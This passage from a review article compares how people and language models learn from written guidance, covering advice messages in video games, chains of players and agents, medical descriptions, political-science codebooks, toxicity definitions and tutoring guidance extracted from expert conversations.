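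Human players wrote about how the game works in 88% of their messages, how to lose in 74% and how to win in 64%. Longer messages helped more, as did messages that explained in detail how to win. Messages that helped people tended to help models too, but the correlation between the two gains was only 0.17.

### Knowledge or wording

People learned about equally well from human and model advice, since the difference of 0.035 in favour of model advice could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Models clearly did better with advice from other models. This may be because the model teachers had learned more about the games, or because the human messages were harder for a model to use. One player compared orange to the Terminator, which most people will take to mean that orange chases and kills you. Others recommended looking for safe patterns or admitted to being confused, and neither remark corresponds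 to a rule of the game.

To separate the two, Colas and colleagues had the model study the human players' games and write advice from them. Other models learned better from this advice than from the players' own messages, by 0.21. The researchers attribute the difference to how people and models communicate.

This is reasonable evidence that wording matters, but the test keeps only the experience the same. A model that analyses a person's game may notice rules that the person missed, so its advice could contain more knowledge as well as being clearer. The direction of the result is also more believable than its size, because the figure of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the others. Human advice raised the models' score by 0.04, so this advice would have raised it by about 0.25, nearly three times as much as advice from models that had played the games themselves.

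Model students have an advantage with model-written text because the same Llama model writes the advice and estimates how likely a speaker would be to write it. In mathematics, familiar wording also seemed to partly explain why models learned more from model-written solutions.

### Advice for a plain language model

Colas and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B by itself, without the candidate rule sets. It kept notes and reasoned before every move, but didn't complete a single level in seven of the ten games. Human advice made no significant difference. Even with advice, the model typically completed the first level in only three games. The model had trouble working out rules, making plans and carrying them out, and a description of the rules helps mainly with the first.

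This result is out of date for language models. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave newer reasoning models the full history of their moves in games from the same family. Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on another set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and that in one setting it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

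People still outperform models in some respects. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with odd rules for *Learn2Play Bench*, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The best person's peak score was 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, although Claude had the higher average over all attempts (61.0 to 53.5). All three tests show that current models need a player's advice less than Llama did, but none of them gave the models such advice, so they don't measure how well the models would use it.

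### Where words helped and where they didn't

People gained very little from advice in games that need quick reactions, such as aliens, in which the player shoots moving squares and dodges their fire. A player can understand that instruction perfectly and still be too slow. Models that read other models' advice improved in all the games, which suggests that the rules were worth knowing even there. But the models received the exact position of every square and could plan by simulation, so they had much less of a problem with execution, even with a built-in delay to imitate human reaction times. (Colas and colleagues list portals, a game with teleporters and several hazards, both among the games where advice helped most and among those where people gained little.)

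Part of the difficulty in plaqueAttack was that people left things out of their messages. The player defends red and yellow squares against attackers and can also revive squares that have already fallen. Players often discovered that they could revive squares but didn't mention it. One published human message contains only the advice to shoot the attackers before they reach the red and yellow squares. A model's message for the same game also includes the fact that touching a green square turns it yellow and touching a blue one turns it red. Students who learned from their message that they could revive squares did so 43% to 62% sooner.

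In the game relational, people described the rules too loosely for the model to use. The aim is to get rid of the blue squares by pushing them into yellow ones, which the player may first have to make from other colours. One person wrote that you should move the orange cubes to "merge the darkblue and white cubes". Dark blue is the player, and according to a model's message, touching white is fatal. The writer may have understood little of the game. Among people who played without advice, 40% completed fewer than two of its four levels.

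Advice worked for all kinds of student when the key fact was short and hard to guess. In avoidGeorge, an enemy called George turns green squares purple, and the player has to keep at least one square green until the time runs out. The median person without advice didn't complete any level. The game makes sense once someone explains the aim and that the space bar can turn purple squares green again. Similarly, pushBoulders and jaws have dangers that are easy to name and remember.

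### When the advice is wrong

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. For the game relational, one person advised pushing the blue squares into the orange ones, when they have to touch yellow ones. Such a mistake is fairly easy to discover, because a player who follows the advice will see that nothing useful happens.

A false warning is harder to discover because it gives players a reason not to test it. One player of avoidGeorge wrote that the green squares were dangerous, though they are harmless. The person and the model that read this message never touched the squares in their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average over the same period. One message and two students are too few to show how often false warnings have this effect. Students of invented categories also repeated their teachers' errors, but they had no labelled creatures to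 check the explanations against, whereas these two students could have touched a green square at any time.

Agents can mislead themselves in the same way. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Li and colleagues describe an agent that failed with one combination and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. They argue that complete records of past attempts can be more useful than such summaries, because the agent can recheck the evidence when a conclusion is wrong.

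### Chains of players

A player with only two lives will not learn much about a difficult game, but the next player can start from what the first one wrote. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten games, with two lives per game, and left a message for the next person in the chain. They could edit, extend or delete the message they had received, which was already in the text box.

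The first players, who had no message, completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before, and players needed fewer key presses to finish a level. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives, even though each new member of a chain had to learn the controls and start again from the first level. Across games, the areas under the learning curves for chains and lone players had a correlation of 0.87, though this mainly shows that the same games were hard for both.

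Progress along the chain of players was uneven. Sometimes one player completed a whole game and the next failed its first level, especially in games that depend on keyboard skill. Often the player after that completed the game. Weaker players tended to change the message less, so they passed on the knowledge even when they couldn't use it. A player's score can therefore be a poor measure of the message they pass on.

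The median message grew from two sentences to six. Players completed more of a game if their message had more concrete statements about how the game worked or what to do. Remarks such as "Not sure, was unsuccessful" made no clear difference. Length made no difference either once Tessler and colleagues had accounted for the kinds of sentence. Colas and colleagues found that longer messages helped, perhaps because they also contained more facts.

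Colas and colleagues then ran their model in chains of ten, again giving each model two lives. Performance rose over the generations in eight of the games, and in the other two the first model had already mastered the game. But later models sometimes did worse than earlier ones in plaqueAttack and relational. In relational, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, so a model with only two lives may fail even if it knows the rules. In plaqueAttack, a player can either destroy the attackers or win back fallen squares, and a message that describes only one strategy may keep the next model from trying the other. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them, for instance by giving later models more lives.

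In theory, advice can do more harm than an occasional relapse. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulate learners who estimate how often three outcomes occur. Each learner sees one new observation, then passes on its belief through a channel that can carry only limited information. When the channel is good but imperfect, knowledge builds up almost as fast as with perfect communication. When it is mediocre, progress levels off after some generations. When it is poor, later learners end up worse off than the first, who had no teacher.

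The reason is that a garbled message can still convey a confident belief. If nothing gets through the channel, the learner typically receives a belief equivalent to having already seen each of the three outcomes three times. That belief implies equal rates, but the true rates are 70%, 20% and 10%, and one real observation can hardly outweigh nine imaginary ones. But these learners always believe the message, while a person can ignore one that seems useless.

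### What gets lost at each handover

The human chains don't show how much knowledge was lost between one player and the next. Liu (2026) measured this loss in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using six language models in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Scores ran from 0 to 5.

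After eight lives, the chains of four of the six models had got about as far as a single agent does in four lives, and the other two fell short of that. In lives five to eight, the chains kept between 52% and 81% of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. This is the share recovered, with uninformed play instead of chance as the baseline. The teachers were models, so the result is only indirect evidence about human advice.

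The 300-character limit was not the main problem. Every world came with a designer's note that stated all its rules within that limit, and every model given this note averaged at least 4.6. Two further conditions show where the loss occurred. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

| What each new life starts from | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
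| A note of the same length based on the record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from basing each note on the last one. If a rule takes several lives to work out, each writer sees only part of the evidence, doesn't recognise its importance and leaves it out, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations. The ten worlds are an extreme selection, but the pattern was similar across all 56, where notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

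Missing rules were a much bigger problem than false ones. In GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes, about half the facts were right and only 6% were wrong. But when a note contained a false statement, the next writer repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Having the model revise the inherited note, as the players in Tessler and colleagues' study did, raised its score on the ten hardest worlds only from 1.65 to 1.98.

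Human chains may lose less than this, but the two experiments differ too much to tell. Liu changed the layout after every life, so a note about a successful route did not help the next agent. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment, players started each game from the same first level as the previous player, so they could pass on the route as well as the rules.

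## Expert guidance written for large language models

The rules in Liu's text worlds were invented, so a model could learn them only by playing or from a note. In medicine and politics, by contrast, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about topics such as whooping cough and protest marches before any expert explains them. If it does well with an explanation, it might have done well anyway, as Hase and Bansal warned about explanations of single examples. The no-explanation baseline is therefore more important for stronger models.

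### Medical descriptions and tables

In *TABLET*, Slack and Singh (2023) gave language models written instructions for 20 prediction tasks on tables. In ten of the tasks, the model must decide whether a disease belongs on the list of possible diagnoses for a patient. For these, they used symptom descriptions from two consumer health websites and from the Merck Manual, a reference for professionals. In one example, a patient has a cough, a runny nose and pain in both ears. Without instructions, ChatGPT wrongly answered that whooping cough was a possibility. Given instructions that described fits of coughing ending in a whoop, it correctly ruled the disease out.

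On average, the descriptions raised the F1 score of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 by 20% and that of ChatGPT by 10%. When the prompt also contained four labelled patients, the gains were 44% and 13%, and the models reached 66 and 68 out of 100, which implies scores of roughly 46 and 60 without the descriptions. ChatGPT's smaller gain is largely due to its higher starting score.

XGBoost, a standard program for learning from tables, scored 94 after training on all the labelled patients, so the models missed much of the information in the tables. Slack and Singh tested no doctors, so there is no human score for comparison, and the people who wrote the medical texts were not writing for this task.

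TABLET includes one direct comparison of teacher and student, in which the teachers are very simple classifiers rather than people. The researchers fitted these classifiers to the labelled data and had GPT-3 turn their logic into prose. Given that prose, Flan-T5 scored on average 33% higher than the classifiers that compare each case with a typical member of each class, and 91% higher than those that use one-condition rules. The prose contained only the classifiers' logic, so the extra accuracy most likely came from Flan-T5's earlier training.

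Slack and Singh swapped the labels in the instructions for six tasks to test whether the models followed the text at all. On a two-label task, a model that followed the swapped version exactly would change every answer, but Flan-T5 typically kept 52% of its answers. Ignoring an instruction may sometimes be sensible, however. One of the instructions generated from the data recommends considering Ebola if the patient has *not* recently been abroad, the opposite of what a doctor would expect.

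These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a recent model would use a medical manual. Researchers have tested newer models more thoroughly on political texts.

### Codebooks for political texts

Political scientists who turn news reports into data write a codebook, which defines each category for the coders who label the texts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) collected three, covering political violence in Pakistan, protests in the United States, and statements in party manifestos. The definitions often depart from ordinary usage. In the codebook on Pakistan, a riot is a clash in which neither side is a state force, so a crowd fighting the police counts as a "violent political demonstration". Projects also differ on whether rallies in support of a person count as protests. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares several real definitions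 of "protest", which range from about 40 words to more than 700.

With the whole codebook in the prompt, the best small model that Halterman and Keith tested scored 57 F1 on violence, 65 on protests and 21 on manifestos, which have 142 categories. Always giving the most common label would score 16, 51 and 3. The researchers also removed parts of the violence codebook to see which mattered. Most removals lowered the score, but once only the label names and definitions were left, deleting the definitions raised it.

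In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same texts, with 49 manifesto categories, and included a larger model. They compared prompts containing only the label names, the codebook, or labelled examples similar to the text to be labelled.

| Student and prompt | Violence | Protests | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, label names | 44.9 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
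| Mistral 7B, codebook | 54.8 | 65.8 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B, similar examples | 77.8 | 71.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, label names | 59.1 | 66.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, codebook | 70.4 | 65.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, similar examples | 80.5 | 68.5 | 61.0 |

The codebook raised scores by 10 or 11 points on violence and by between one and four on manifestos, but didn't improve them on protests. Labelled examples helped more on every task, but the models may not have learned much about the categories from them. A program that gives the most common label among the same examples, without any language model, achieved between 74% and 93% of Mistral's improvement on violence and manifestos.

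The table can't be used to measure the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's. The human coders' own labels serve as the correct answers, so the coders count as right even where they made mistakes. When Halterman and Keith read samples of the texts, they judged 4% to 10% of the labels to be wrong.

A codebook helps most when the category names alone don't make clear what belongs in each category. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on reports of what one political actor did to another. Their codebook classifies an activist's announcing a hunger strike as threatening, carrying it out as protesting, and ending it as yielding. The average F1 score on the 15 categories rose from 45.7 with label names alone to 57.4 with short definitions, and to 63.3 with examples and rules for difficult cases.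 When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score from 89.3 to 91.4.

For an earlier system, researchers had turned the codebook into handwritten hypotheses and a decision tree. That system scored 82.4 on the 15 categories. As with BabbleLabble's rules, much of the work was putting the expert's text into a form the student could apply reliably.

### Whether models follow the definitions

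A higher score with a codebook doesn't prove that the model applies the codebook's definitions. Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. A model passed only if it rejected the category when both the note and the elephant sentence were present, and in no other case. Both models they tested did poorly.

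Mishra and colleagues gave every definition the wrong label. If the definition of an assassination appeared under "riot", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label an assassination a riot. Mistral gave the label required by the new codebook for 11% of the texts on protests (random picking would give 12.5%), 13% of those on violence (8%) and 3% of those on manifestos (2%). It gave the original label for 56%, 21% and 30%, respectively. In a smaller test, Llama 3.3 70B followed the swapped definitions for about a quarter of the texts on protests and violence, but for none of those on manifestos.

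After training on labelled texts, the models followed the codebook's swapped definitions better in only one of six cases, and by only two points. Their agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 points, even when the codebook contradicted those labels. Relabelling the examples to match the swapped definitions helped much more, raising Mistral's F1 under the new scheme from about 2 to between 49 and 70.

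Swapping labels is a severe test, since even a human coder might well suspect a misprint if an assassination were defined as a riot. According to *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when definitions conflicted with its prior knowledge. He and colleagues found that their models also did badly with swapped labels, but the prompt still contained some of the original names, which could have confused a human coder too. Their test of order is easier to interpret. Reversing the entries in the full codebook changed 21% of the answers, although the definitions stayed the same. Accuracy remained at about 62%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

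Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used a more realistic kind of wrong definition. They asked nine models to find toxic comments in five data sets, each with its own definition of toxicity, and sometimes gave the models the definition from a different data set.

| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name of the task only | 80.3% |
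| Correct definition | 82.0% |
| Definition from another data set (average of six) | 80.0% |

Always answering "not toxic" would score about 76%, judging by the share of toxic comments in the full data sets. Naming the task therefore raised the score by about four points over that baseline, and giving the correct definition added less than two more. One of the wrong definitions, written for hate speech in comments on Fox News, scored 82.6%, slightly higher than the correct ones.

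Narrow definitions made the models call fewer comments toxic, and broad ones made them call more comments toxic. These shifts corrected only some of the models' mistakes and created others. Definitions, examples and other changes to the prompt corrected 35% of the errors that the models made when given only the task's name. Since about 20% of their answers were wrong, those corrections alone should have raised accuracy by seven points. The actual gains were below two points, so the changes must have introduced almost as many errors as they corrected.

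Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a comment toxic. Models whose explanation was closer to a data set's official definition tended to be more accurate on that data set, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between data sets. So a model's accuracy depended partly on how closely it already agreed with the teacher.

### Models and people with the same codebook

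Although these three studies appeared in 2026, most of their models date from 2023 and 2024. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each question. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labelled the texts independently, as did 13 models and 165 crowd workers, all using the same codebook.

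The recent models agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that divided the students. This is good evidence that a recent model can use written guidance as well as a careful person. But the comparison is between two kinds of student. The researchers had reconstructed most of the codebooks from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help, and the experts who designed the original categories were not the standard. (The main findings also held for three studies with original, more detailed codebooks.)

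Agreement could also arise because people and models share an everyday idea of the category and hardly need the codebook. But when Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models, which suggests that the text mattered.

A codebook can also leave out things that its authors took for granted. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe one for statements about European summits, which sorts them by whether a politician claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes the outcome. Researchers measure the coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

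alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. If coders would disagree on half the texts by chance, the original coders disagreed on 11% of them and the independent coders on about 28.5%. Tai and Li suspect that the original coders had settled many difficult cases in discussion and never wrote the decisions down, though the independent coders may have been less careful.

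Careful reading can't supply a rule that is missing from a codebook, but a model's errors can help to find such omissions. Tai and Li had Llama 3.3 70B label texts with two codebooks, then read a few of its errors of each common type and decided whether they came from the model, the codebook or the official label. They rewrote only the unclear entries, and the errors linked to those entries became less frequent on new texts.

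### Know-how that experts don't put into words

Tacit knowledge is what experts use but do not put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, the surgeons left out most of their decisions when teaching an emergency procedure. A model might still find some of this knowledge in what experts do.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring, using conversations with first to fifth grade pupils that each end in a pupil's mistake. In one, the pupil is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and answers ten. The novice tutor called this a good try and gave the pupil a point for responding. An expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

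The experts' own account of their thinking came from earlier research, which used interviews with four expert tutors to develop a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "Provide a hint". To produce an alternative account, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead to the right answer. In one further condition, GPT-4o was limited to three steps, and in another it wrote the steps without seeing any conversations.

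In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies to five mistakes each. All saw three examples of expert replies first, and all but one group also received a set of steps. The expert-novice gap is the rating of the expert's reply minus the rating of the novice's reply in the same conversation, averaged over usefulness and caring.

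| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guidance | Expert-novice gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps by GPT-4o, no conversations | +0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps by GPT-4o from conversations, limited to three | +0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps by GPT-4o from conversations, no limit | +0.72 | −0.09 |

Both GPT-4o and the novices did significantly better with the unrestricted steps from the conversations than with the framework from the interviews. The novices' replies were rated about as highly as the experts', although the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.7 points.

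These figures measure rated quality rather than accuracy, so they are not teacher-student gaps like those in the mushroom task. Nobody measured whether the replies helped pupils learn. As a check on GPT-4o's ratings, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality closest to good teaching.

Most of the extracted steps' advantage over the interview framework was in tone. Among the novices, the difference was large for caring (0.82 points) and not significant for usefulness. The extracted steps begin with acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies by novices who had read them opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of the replies by novices who had read the steps written without conversations. In the experts' framework, encouragement is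 only one option in a long list. Opening with praise is good advice, and experts can surely put it into words, but the interviews may have focused on how tutors diagnose and correct errors.

The format of the guidance may also matter. With the framework, the tutor chooses from lists, while the eight steps are direct instructions. When GPT-4o had to fit its findings from the conversations into three steps, the resulting guidance was not significantly better than the experts' framework in either study. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a model's unrestricted summary of expert conversations made better guidance than one particular framework from interviews, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

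### What the model could do without the experts

In the first study, the experts' own replies were rated only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. By this measure there was almost no gap to close, and with guidance of any kind GPT-4o was rated higher than the experts. The scale may underrate the experts, because it rewards warmth and they were not writing with its criteria in mind. Even so, GPT-4o started so close to the experts that the ratings give little support to a claim that their knowledge brought it up to their level.

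GPT-4o also wrote useful guidance without seeing an expert at work. The steps it produced from its training alone improved its replies by 0.43 points, almost as much as the experts' framework did. Using the conversations raised the gain by 0.28 points to 0.72, so at most two fifths of it came from the experts in this experiment. General tips from a college website on correcting students did about as well overall as the steps from the conversations, though the replies written with the tips were less useful and more caring.

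Cho and colleagues argue that the model learned from the experts, because the quality of its replies depended on how many conversations it had seen. With one to three conversations, the ratings were unstable and fell to around or below the experts' level, while with many they were consistently higher. But the steps written without any conversations had also outscored the experts, so a few conversations seem to have made the guidance worse than none. Perhaps GPT-4o described the particular mistakes in those few conversations, much as the crowd workers in CLUES found patterns in 16 rows.

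The researchers repeated the first study with three versions of Claude, each of which wrote the steps, used them and rated the replies. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, the steps from the conversations again beat the experts' framework, but they were not significantly better than the steps the same model wrote without any conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did better with the experts' framework than with any steps it wrote itself.

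Newer models may therefore gain less from expert guidance on a subject as well documented as primary-school arithmetic. That would not apply to a coding team's unwritten conventions, which no model can have read. A fair test of expert guidance for a strong model needs to compare it with both the same model working without guidance and the same model using guidance it wrote itself.
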